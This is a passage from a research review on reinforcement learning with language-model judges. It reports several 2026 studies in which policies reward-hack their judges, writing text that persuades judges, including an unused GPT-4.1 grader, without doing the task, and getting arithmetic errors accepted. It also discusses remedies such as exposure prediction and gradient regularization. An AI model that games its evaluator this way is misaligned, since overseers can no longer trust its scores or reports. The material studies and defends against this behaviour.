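| One random opponent per answer | 8 | 64 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 63 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 189 |
| All pairs | 28 | 2,016 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 4,032 |

Wei and colleagues trained the judge using only supervised fine-tuning, on about 49,000 preferences between stories or greetings. The judge first writes criteria for the request, such as atmosphere and plot twists for a scary story, and then names the better text. To reduce position bias, they swapped the order of the two texts in half of the training examples. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 80.7% agreement on LitBench, a set of story comparisons, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73.1%. Most of the judge's training data also came from LitBench, so it was tested on material similar to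 what it had trained on.

After reinforcement learning, the policy with 8 billion parameters scored 82.4 on WritingBench, up from 77.1. The smallest policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved more, from 63.1 to 73.7. The share of the larger policy's short Chinese greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. Other language models graded these tests. The judge's verdict was only one part of the reward.

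### Adding fixed rules

Wei and colleagues also subtract 5 points if the policy writes a long text without planning it first, or plans a short one, and up to 5 more if the text has the wrong length. The judge never sees the plan. A long story that wins its comparison but has no plan gets 2 − 5 = −3, less than the −2 for a planned story that loses, so the planning rule outweighs the judge's verdict whenever the two conflict.

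The policy learns to tell which requests need a plan. The paper describes this ability as emergent, but the penalty trains it directly. The penalty also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement in writing came from the judge.

Yang and colleagues give their rule less weight, adding 1 point to the tournament reward if the answer has the required format. The best answer in a group therefore gets the same reward with the wrong format (1 + 0) as the worst answer gets with the right format (0 + 1). A rule's weight sets how much quality, as the judge sees it, a developer is willing to give up for compliance.

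### Ranks instead of scores

Scores from a pointwise judge can also be turned into ranks. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep a reward model that scores each answer separately, but replace GRPO's advantage with one that depends only on the order of the scores:

advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (number of answers − 1)

The best answer always gets 2, the worst always gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. The rationale is that reward models learn from preferences between answers, so the order of two scores should be more reliable than the distance between them.

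Suppose four answers score 7.4, 7.3, 7.2 and 3.0. GRPO gives them advantages of 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and −1.50, so it rewards the first three almost equally. GOPO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which separates the three good answers but also makes the third one less likely, even though it scored only 0.2 below the best. This is an improvement if the reward model orders close answers correctly, but it amplifies noise if the small differences are mostly noise.

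Choi and colleagues tested GOPO on summaries, chat and instruction following, using Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and eight answers per prompt. On summaries and chat, GOPO took about half as many steps as GRPO to reach GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts. When GPT-5 judged answers from the two kinds of policy at the same point in training, GOPO came out ahead in most comparisons, but its win rate was near 60% at best and close to 50% in many cases, especially on chat.

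Some of GOPO's speed could come from larger updates rather than from ranks. With eight answers, its average squared advantage is 1.71 times GRPO's, so its advantages are typically about 1.3 times as large. Choi and colleagues show that this makes updates larger and moves the policy away from its starting point faster. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.3 would show how much the ranks themselves contribute.

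The rewards in these experiments came from scalar models, whose scores are rarely equal. Pointwise generative judges often give several answers the same whole number, so a developer would need expected scores or a rule for ties to rank the answers. GOPO offers less benefit with pairwise judges, because their win rates are already evenly spaced if their verdicts form a consistent order.

### A policy that judges itself

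In the experiments described so far, the judge and the policy are separate models. DeepSeek (2026) uses a single model for both in DeepSeek-V4, a family of open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

DeepSeek first trains specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. When a task is easy to check, fixed rules or test cases provide the reward. For other tasks, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model, replacing the scalar reward models DeepSeek used before, and evaluates outputs on data that comes with rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the same weights to both answer and judge.

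DeepSeek says that the model's scores are highly robust because it can use its own reasoning when it judges, and that it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The one-paragraph description contains no measurements to support these claims. It also doesn't explain what reward the model gets for a good judgment, although the human annotations presumably provide some of the labels.

There is reason to expect a judge that shares its weights with the policy to work, because it gets better at solving tasks as the policy does. This should help on checkable tasks, where the main weakness of DeepSeek's earlier judge, DeepSeek-GRM, was working out the right answer. Developers also avoid training a second large model, though they still need compute to generate the judgments.

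The risk is that the policy and the judge share blind spots. If the model has learned a false date, it may write that date in an answer and then accept it when grading. A separate judge with different training data is more likely to catch the error. Training could also shift the model's answers and its grading standards in the same direction, for example toward longer texts, and only outside labels would reveal the shift. DeepSeek's description doesn't compare this design with a separate judge of similar ability, though that comparison would be informative.

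The judge's verdicts reach the finished model indirectly, through distillation. DeepSeek combines more than ten specialists into a final model, which writes its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. Habits that a specialist picked up from a faulty reward can therefore pass to the final model.

### Choosing training data for software agents

A judge's verdict can also affect training without entering an advantage formula. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a judge to build a supervised fine-tuning dataset. Their agent fixes bugs in real software by reading files, editing code and running commands. Unit tests show whether the final fix works, but a successful agent may still have tried to open files that don't exist, or introduced errors and repaired them later. A reward based only on the tests is the same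 for these attempts as for efficient ones.

In one version of the method, the agent proposes several possible actions at every step. The judge scores each action on four equally weighted rubrics: whether it follows the recommended workflow, how much useful information it yields, how well it uses the information the agent already has, and whether it avoids errors and repetition. The agent then carries out the action with the highest total score. A finished attempt enters the training data only if its fix passes all the tests.

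In the other version, the agent carries out several sequences of actions, and the judge compares them in pairs after a fixed number of steps. The agent continues from the sequence with the highest win rate. Differences are easier to detect because the judge has the results of each sequence, but poor behavior can persist until the next comparison. Huang and colleagues recommend judging single steps if the judge is strong and longer sequences if it is weaker.

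The judge was seed-1.6-thinking, a prompted reasoning model from ByteDance. It also received the correct fix for each bug, which is available for training tasks but not for new ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 of the selected attempts. They report that it solved more bugs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, than a model trained on attempts selected by the tests alone. It also showed fewer of the unwanted habits.

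Mistakes by the judge do less damage here than in reinforcement learning. A poor choice can make an attempt longer or clumsier, but it can't put a fix that fails the tests into the training data. The researchers also collect the data before they update the agent, so the agent can't adapt to the judge's weaknesses over hundreds of updates.

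## What happens when a policy is trained against a trained judge?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy has hundreds of updates to adapt to its judge's weaknesses. The Meta and Yale researchers followed policies for as many as 1,200 updates. Judges that score answers without reasoning led to reward hacking at every size. When the judges had learned a stronger model's reasoning, that model rated the resulting policies very highly, but inspection showed that their answers were not good enough to justify the ratings.

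### Two scores for every policy

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues but uses language models as judges in place of scalar reward models. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, labeled the training data for the smaller judges. Each smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training a policy with GRPO. At intervals during training, both the smaller judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to the same 1,000 held-out prompts.

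Suppose the smaller judge's average score rises from 6 to 7.5 and then to 9, while the gold judge's rises from 6 to 7 and then falls to 3 (invented numbers). The answers improved by the gold judge's standard during the first part of training. During the second part, the policy exploited errors that the smaller judge makes and the gold judge doesn't.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three policies, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion, because they take more compute to train and run.

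### Judges without reasoning

Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually reached the maximum average score of 9 from their own judge. Scores from the gold judge rose at first and then fell, and by the end of training every policy showed severe reward hacking. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but none of the four judge sizes prevented the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

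The resemblance to Gao and colleagues' scalar proxies is unsurprising, because a judge that writes only a digit also has to assess the answer in a single pass.

An average score of 9 over 1,000 varied prompts should have looked suspicious even without a gold judge, since no model of this size answers everything perfectly. GRPO may also make the problem worse when scores are near the maximum, because it magnifies the tiny differences that remain between them, and these are unlikely to reflect quality.

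### Judges that learned the teacher's reasoning

The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then gone through reinforcement learning. The policies trained against them also ended up with nearly the highest possible rewards, but this time the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues took the sudden rise as a sign that, after enough exploration, the policies had found an effective way to get high rewards.

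The result depended on the judge's size and training. Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked higher than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, and the later hacking was less severe, but their gold scores still declined. When the judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason but not trained as a judge, rewards rose quickly while scores from the gold judge improved only a little.

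Further variants show which part of the training mattered. In one, the judges reasoned but were trained only by reinforcement learning on the gold judge's scores, without access to its reasoning. Policies trained against them hacked the reward, as did policies trained against judges without reasoning. In another, a judge without reasoning used the gold judge's rubrics, both in its own training and while grading the policy. Policies trained against it also hacked the reward.

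The third variant shortened the judge's reasoning. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning earned high rewards from it fastest, and they hacked the reward more severely than policies trained against the judge with medium-length reasoning. The judge with medium-length reasoning produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained against the judges with long reasoning.

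### Equal agreement, unequal policies

A developer who chose among these judges by static accuracy would have chosen badly. The table lists them by their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of 738 answers (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100).

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
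| 8 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 8 billion, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better than short reasoning, worse than long |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Severe hacking |
| 4 billion, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Severe hacking |
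| 8 billion, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | More hacking than with medium reasoning |

The judge that agreed most with the gold judge led to severe hacking, while one of the two most successful judges ranked near the bottom in agreement. Three judges had almost the same agreement, 85.9 to 86.0, but the policies trained against them had three different outcomes. Rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement but did not prevent the hacking.

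The probable reason is that ordinary language models wrote the test answers. Two judges can score those answers alike and still disagree completely on the unusual answers a policy writes after hundreds of updates.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges, one with reasoning and one without, and used each to train the Llama policy. Again, the policy trained with the reasoning judge did very well under the gold judge. The policy trained with the other judge showed severe hacking, even though that judge had matched the gold judge's choice on 90% of test pairs.

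### What the high scores rewarded

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies trained with reasoning judges had earned their high scores by writing text that persuaded the judges without doing the task. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge did this consistently across the 100 or so answers they inspected. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, failed to detect this despite its rule against manipulative answers, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

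The effect carried over to GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the grader for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 difficult prompts, mostly on subjects such as software and mathematics. It compares each answer with one from a fixed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the difficult prompts. The scores below are win rates corrected for style.

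| Model | Creative writing | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

On creative writing, both versions of an 8-billion-parameter model ranked above Gemini 2.5 and close to o3, a frontier model of 2025. They also ranked well above GPT-4.1, which judged them. Without the style correction, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of the others.

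The policy trained with the pointwise judge did less well on the difficult prompts, where it lost to o3-mini more often than it won. Its score of 39.1% is still far above that of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The pairwise judge may have had the advantage because Arena-Hard also compares answers in pairs, but that judge was twice the size of the pointwise one, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

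A small team that trained this policy without reading its answers could easily have reported these rankings as a success, because the reward and the benchmark score rose together and looked like independent evidence of improvement.

### A language model as the truth

The study aimed to train policies that score highly with gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, and training against reasoning judges achieved this. But both kinds of judges led to reward hacking. Policies trained against judges without reasoning misled only the training judge, while those trained against distilled reasoning judges also misled the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

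Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that a judge must have access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective, and suggest that the reasoning provides finer-grained supervision than scores alone. A less flattering explanation fits their results equally well. A judge trained only on the gold judge's scores has many weaknesses that the gold judge lacks, and the policy finds one of those first. Training on the reasoning as well leaves fewer of these weaknesses, so the policy has to search for longer and ends up finding one that both judges share. This would explain why it took so long before the scores rose sharply.

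On this reading, the experiment shows that distillation makes a judge a better stand-in for its teacher, even under heavy optimization. That is useful if the teacher is reliable. The experiment can't show that training against distilled judges produces better answers, because no person rated the answers. The slow improvement before step 700 may have been real, but the only evidence for it is the score of a judge that the same policies later exploited.

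*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* also tests gpt-oss-120b, this time as the training judge. On medical and scientific questions, it agreed with the majority vote of a reference panel 92% of the time, compared with 76–82% for GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and leveled off. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving until the last checkpoint, but throughout its training, the panel rejected a noticeable share of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly marked as satisfied. So gpt-oss-120b is a fairly good judge, but it makes errors that a policy can exploit, and this makes it a doubtful standard for evaluating policies trained against judges that learned from it. The paper acknowledges that the panel can also be wrong.

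The strongest effect also comes from a single base model. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models but did not test that explanation. The pairwise experiment used only Llama, so it is unknown how often or how soon other policies would find the same weakness. Still, one success is enough to prove that the weakness exists, and an 8-billion-parameter model exposed it in a 120-billion-parameter judge.

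### A similar experiment with the opposite ranking

In October 2026, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by researchers at SynthLabs and Stanford, reported a similar experiment on creative writing and found that judges without reasoning usually produced the better policies. The gold judge is a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It picks the better story without reasoning, and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained half of these with supervised fine-tuning to give a verdict directly, and the rest with reinforcement learning to reason first.

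The researchers trained their policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update made the preferred story more likely. If the two verdicts disagreed, the researchers dropped the pair. Every ten steps, the gold judge compared the policy's stories with others, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

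The reasoning judges agreed better with the gold judge on fixed pairs at every size, but the policies trained against them reached lower peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons (see table).

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the policy trained without reasoning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) |
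| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Each cell comes from one training run per judge, and another run could give a different result.

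One of the runs with a reasoning judge shows clear reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the training judge's rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy rose by 163 points while the gold judge's fell by 301. By the Elo formula, a story from the later policy would beat one from the earlier policy 72% of the time under the training judge, but 15% of the time under the gold judge. Across all eight comparisons, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others.

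A more accurate version of the same judge can also train a worse policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps, with a static accuracy of 79.2%, produced a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, with 82.3%.

#### Why the rankings differ

The two studies disagree less than they first appear to. The SynthLabs and Stanford judges learned to reason from verdicts alone, since the gold judge writes no reasoning for them to copy. The comparable judges in the Meta and Yale study, those trained only by reinforcement learning, also led to reward hacking. Both studies therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on verdicts gives a judge high static accuracy without making it hard to exploit.

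The studies conflict on judges without reasoning, which failed in every Meta and Yale run but held up fairly well in the later experiment. That experiment differs in many ways that could matter. It ran for about 460 steps, covered only stories, and used DPO, which limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. Hacking might have appeared with longer training.

Another possibility is that each gold judge favored policies trained by judges like itself. The Meta and Yale gold judge reasons at length, and it rated policies higher when the judges that trained them had copied its reasoning. The other gold judge answers directly, as did the judges whose policies it rated higher. The SynthLabs and Stanford paper raises this possibility for its own results and proposes testing it by comparing the gold judge's verdicts on early and late stories with those of the model it was fine-tuned from,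 but nobody has yet run that test.

This gold judge also seems to have rewarded something other than good writing. With a policy and judge of 4 billion parameters each and no reasoning, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. When a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the one trained without reasoning in 42 cases, barely more than half. Neither this study nor the Meta and Yale study collected human ratings of the policies' answers, so they can't settle which judges lead to better writing.

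### Checks against known answers

Where human ratings are missing, researchers can use math problems instead. The judge grades solutions without seeing the correct answers, as it would have to on an open-ended task, and the researchers use those answers to check whether the solutions are correct. These experiments tested the same danger, but with prompted judges rather than trained ones.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The reward was the judge's calibrated probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

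| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| The correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

All four judges accepted more and more answers, although the policy got no better at mathematics and in two cases got much worse. The policy could have improved, since its accuracy rose by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems when Wang used the correct answers as the reward (last row). The smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained too little from this reward to rule out chance. Its flat accuracy under the better judges is therefore weak evidence against them, but there is stronger evidence against the smallest Qwen judge, under which its accuracy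 fell from 33% to 9%.

The accepted mistakes can be simple arithmetic errors. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the largest judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82. Larger Qwen judges accepted fewer wrong solutions than smaller ones, much as larger judges delayed the hacking in the Meta and Yale experiments.

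*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)* reports the same pattern in its baseline runs, where the reward from a language-model judge kept rising while accuracy fell.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether other judges would catch such mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers and was trained on those preferences with DPO. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Training on the correct answers instead raised accuracy by about three points and left the judge's acceptance rate in line with accuracy.

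Zhou then gave the policy's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in the training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after it. The share rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can thus learn to mislead judges from other model families without ever receiving a reward from them, which makes GPT-4.1's high marks for the Llama policy less surprising.

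The effect is much smaller when there are fewer wrong answers to accept. When Zhou let the same model reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy. After training, the gap between the share of answers it accepted and the share that were correct was 9 points, compared with 74 points in the restricted format.

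## Can exploitation of a judge be predicted and reduced?

A judge may accept many kinds of bad answers, but reinforcement learning can reinforce only the ones the policy writes. Tests of the judge alone therefore can't show which weakness a policy will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict this before training by examining the judge and the policy together.

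### Exposure

Their measure, exposure, is the number of bad answers of one kind that the judge can be expected to reward in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of the starting policy's answers that are of this kind × the judge's false-positive rate on them

The table compares two invented behaviors when the policy writes 256 answers per step.

| | Share of answers | Answers per step | False-positive rate | Rewarded answers per step |
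|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior A | 2% | 5.1 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Behavior B | 0.5% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

B fools the judge more reliably, but A earns more than twice as many rewards, so exposure predicts that the policy will exploit A first.

Lyu and colleagues tested such predictions on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the judge compared the policy's final answer with a reference answer. They measured each judge's false-positive rates on 14 kinds of answers that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges accept. For each kind, they gave the judge a fixed example on 471 problems.

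By itself, the policy wrote only 19 answers of any of the 14 kinds in 174,760 samples, so the researchers seeded the behaviors. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with bad ones. Each behavior made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy. The seeding changed how often the policy produced each behavior but did not change the judges' false-positive rates.

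The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. A behavior counted as exploited once two consecutive evaluations on held-out problems found that the rate of wrong answers showing that behavior and accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how well four measures predicted exploitation.

| Measure taken before training | Named the first exploited behavior | AUROC |
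|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Share of the policy's answers alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | – | 0.379 |

(AUROC is the chance that an exploited behavior had a higher risk score than an unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. It covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. Static accuracy can't distinguish between behaviors under the same judge.)

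The false-positive rate alone has a high AUROC partly because it identifies the behaviors that a judge almost always rejects, which are safe from exploitation whatever the policy does. It is much worse at predicting which of the remaining behaviors will be exploited first. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited behavior had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the largest share of the policy's answers.

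Static accuracy predicted exploitation less well than guessing. Fine-tuning a small reasoning model to check answers raised its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. But policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the 14 behaviors on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

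In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two behaviors, which together made up 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that the policy produced one behavior more often, while the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded their predictions before training, and the behavior with the higher exposure came first in all six runs.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, a behavior collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited. At 3.1 rewards per step, a behavior would collect 300 in about 100 steps, or fewer in practice, because each reward makes the behavior more common. In the six later runs, exploitation began earlier than predicted, at 62–73% of the predicted step, but still within the predicted range.

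The prediction covers only the first exploited behavior. In several runs, another behavior later replaced it, one that the judge accepted more often. Once the first behavior makes up most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group's average, so only a behavior with a higher rate can still become more common.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training, and never on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems, and in seven of them the policy exploited the judge on the hard set.

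GRPO rewards an answer relative to its group, so an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when acceptance is rare. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one accepted and 0.54 if six are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers on the hard problems and 61–67% on the easy ones, so the advantage for a bad answer they accepted was about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

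Because the judge rejects some of the bad answers, whether a behavior becomes more common also depends on how its acceptance rate compares with the average for all answers. The judge accepts behavior A 60% of the time. If it accepts 20% of all answers, behavior A does better than average and becomes more common. On easy problems, where the judge accepts 65% of all answers, the same behavior does slightly worse than average and should become less common. When Lyu and colleagues included this comparison in the score, its AUROC rose to 0.993.

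Leaving out hard problems would reduce the risk, but a policy has the most to learn from the problems it rarely solves. The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### How far the prediction applies

The evidence comes from one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and 14 known behaviors that the researchers planted. The policy without planted behaviors did not exploit its judge within 300 steps. The main runs with planted behaviors share just three starting policies, so the 12 successes are not independent tests.

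The method would be harder to apply to open-ended tasks. When a task has a reference answer, a program can label wrong answers, but measuring a judge's false-positive rate on bad essays requires a trustworthy judgment of every essay. Developers also have to know what to look for. The Meta and Yale policies took at least 700 training steps to reach their most effective exploit, and a behavior that never appears in a sample from the starting policy has no measurable exposure. The method seems most useful for ruling out a judge with obvious weaknesses before an expensive training run.

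### Better judges are fooled less deeply

One obvious remedy is a better judge. Wang paired prompted judges with policies in 12 combinations and tested them on grade-school mathematics. Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability by the chance that it scored a correct solution above a wrong one (AUC). The table shows the seven judges that graded the smaller policy, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

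| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Step at which it was half fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 19 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 19 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 39 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 44 |
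| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 192 |

(A judge is half fooled when its false-positive rate has risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. The last value is an estimate, because only one of that judge's four runs reached this point.)

Better judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. The correlation between a judge's AUC and how much the policy fooled it was −0.69 across all 12 pairings, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone did not predict this well, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

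How soon the hacking began was harder to explain. One theory is that a larger gap in ability between the judge and the policy delays it. Wang tested this with two pairings chosen in advance. The smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap than the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, but hacking reached the halfway point 3.5 times sooner with the smaller pair. The judge's own AUC did not clearly predict the timing either. Its correlation with the onset was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. A separate blind test of other predictors was inconclusive.

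Wang's result seems to conflict with that of Lyu and colleagues, who found that static accuracy was not a useful predictor. The results probably differ because the policies exploited different weaknesses. Wang's policies wrote fluent solutions with mistakes, much like the solutions used to measure AUC. The behaviors that Lyu and colleagues seeded look nothing like ordinary solutions, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to how well it grades them.

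A small judge can also be robust. The smallest judge in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues was xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers. It accepted each of the 14 behaviors on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2026 accepted one of the behaviors on 85% of problems, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from the same year accepted each on at most 1.5%.

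### Blocking a known exploit

Once developers know about an exploit, they can write a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one behavior blocked in this way. In two runs, they blocked the behavior that the judge accepted most often. The policy had originally exploited a different behavior, and it did so again. In the other two runs, they blocked the behavior that the policy had exploited first. The policy switched to another one, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

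A rule against one exploit can also make another problem worse. In a 2026 experiment on retrieval-based answering, where a model answers questions using documents it has looked up, adding a format penalty raised verbatim copying from 27% to 99%. A developer who tracked only the format would have thought the penalty worked. Developers therefore need to recheck the model's other behaviors after each change to such a rule.

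### The KL penalty and gradient regularization

Other remedies change how the policy learns rather than changing the judge. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, which also limits what it can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that lets the policy move further but steers it away from places where the reward changes abruptly.

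The gradient shows how the average reward would respond to small changes in the policy's weights, and its length, the gradient norm, shows how steep that response is. Gradient regularization subtracts a charge for steepness:

average reward − γ × (gradient norm)²

Suppose two policies both earn an average reward of 4 but have gradient norms of 3 and 1 (invented numbers). With γ at 0.1, the first scores 4 − 0.1 × 3² = 3.1 and the second scores 4 − 0.1 × 1² = 3.9, so training favors the second.

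The argument for this penalty is that small changes to an answer should rarely change its true quality much. If the judge gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong. A policy that settles on a narrow peak in the reward is therefore likely to be exploiting an error, while a broad, flat region is safer. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions under several assumptions. Text is not continuous, and in mathematics one changed digit can make a right answer wrong, so the evidence for language models is mainly experimental.

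Qwen2.5 policies were trained on GSM8K with a prompted 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. For comparison, policies were also trained with a fixed rule that checks the answer. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

| Reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
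| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy almost stopped solving problems and wrote text that misled the judge. The KL penalty and gradient regularization both prevented this, but gradient regularization led to much higher accuracy. Policies trained with the judge still did worse than those trained with the fixed rule, so neither remedy fully made up for the judge's errors. Gradient regularization also improved accuracy by three to four points when policies were trained with the fixed rule, so some of its benefit is unrelated to keeping the policy from misleading a judge.

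The method adds little computing time. In one setup, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The gradient norm may also serve as a warning, because it rose when the unregularized policy began to hack the judge.

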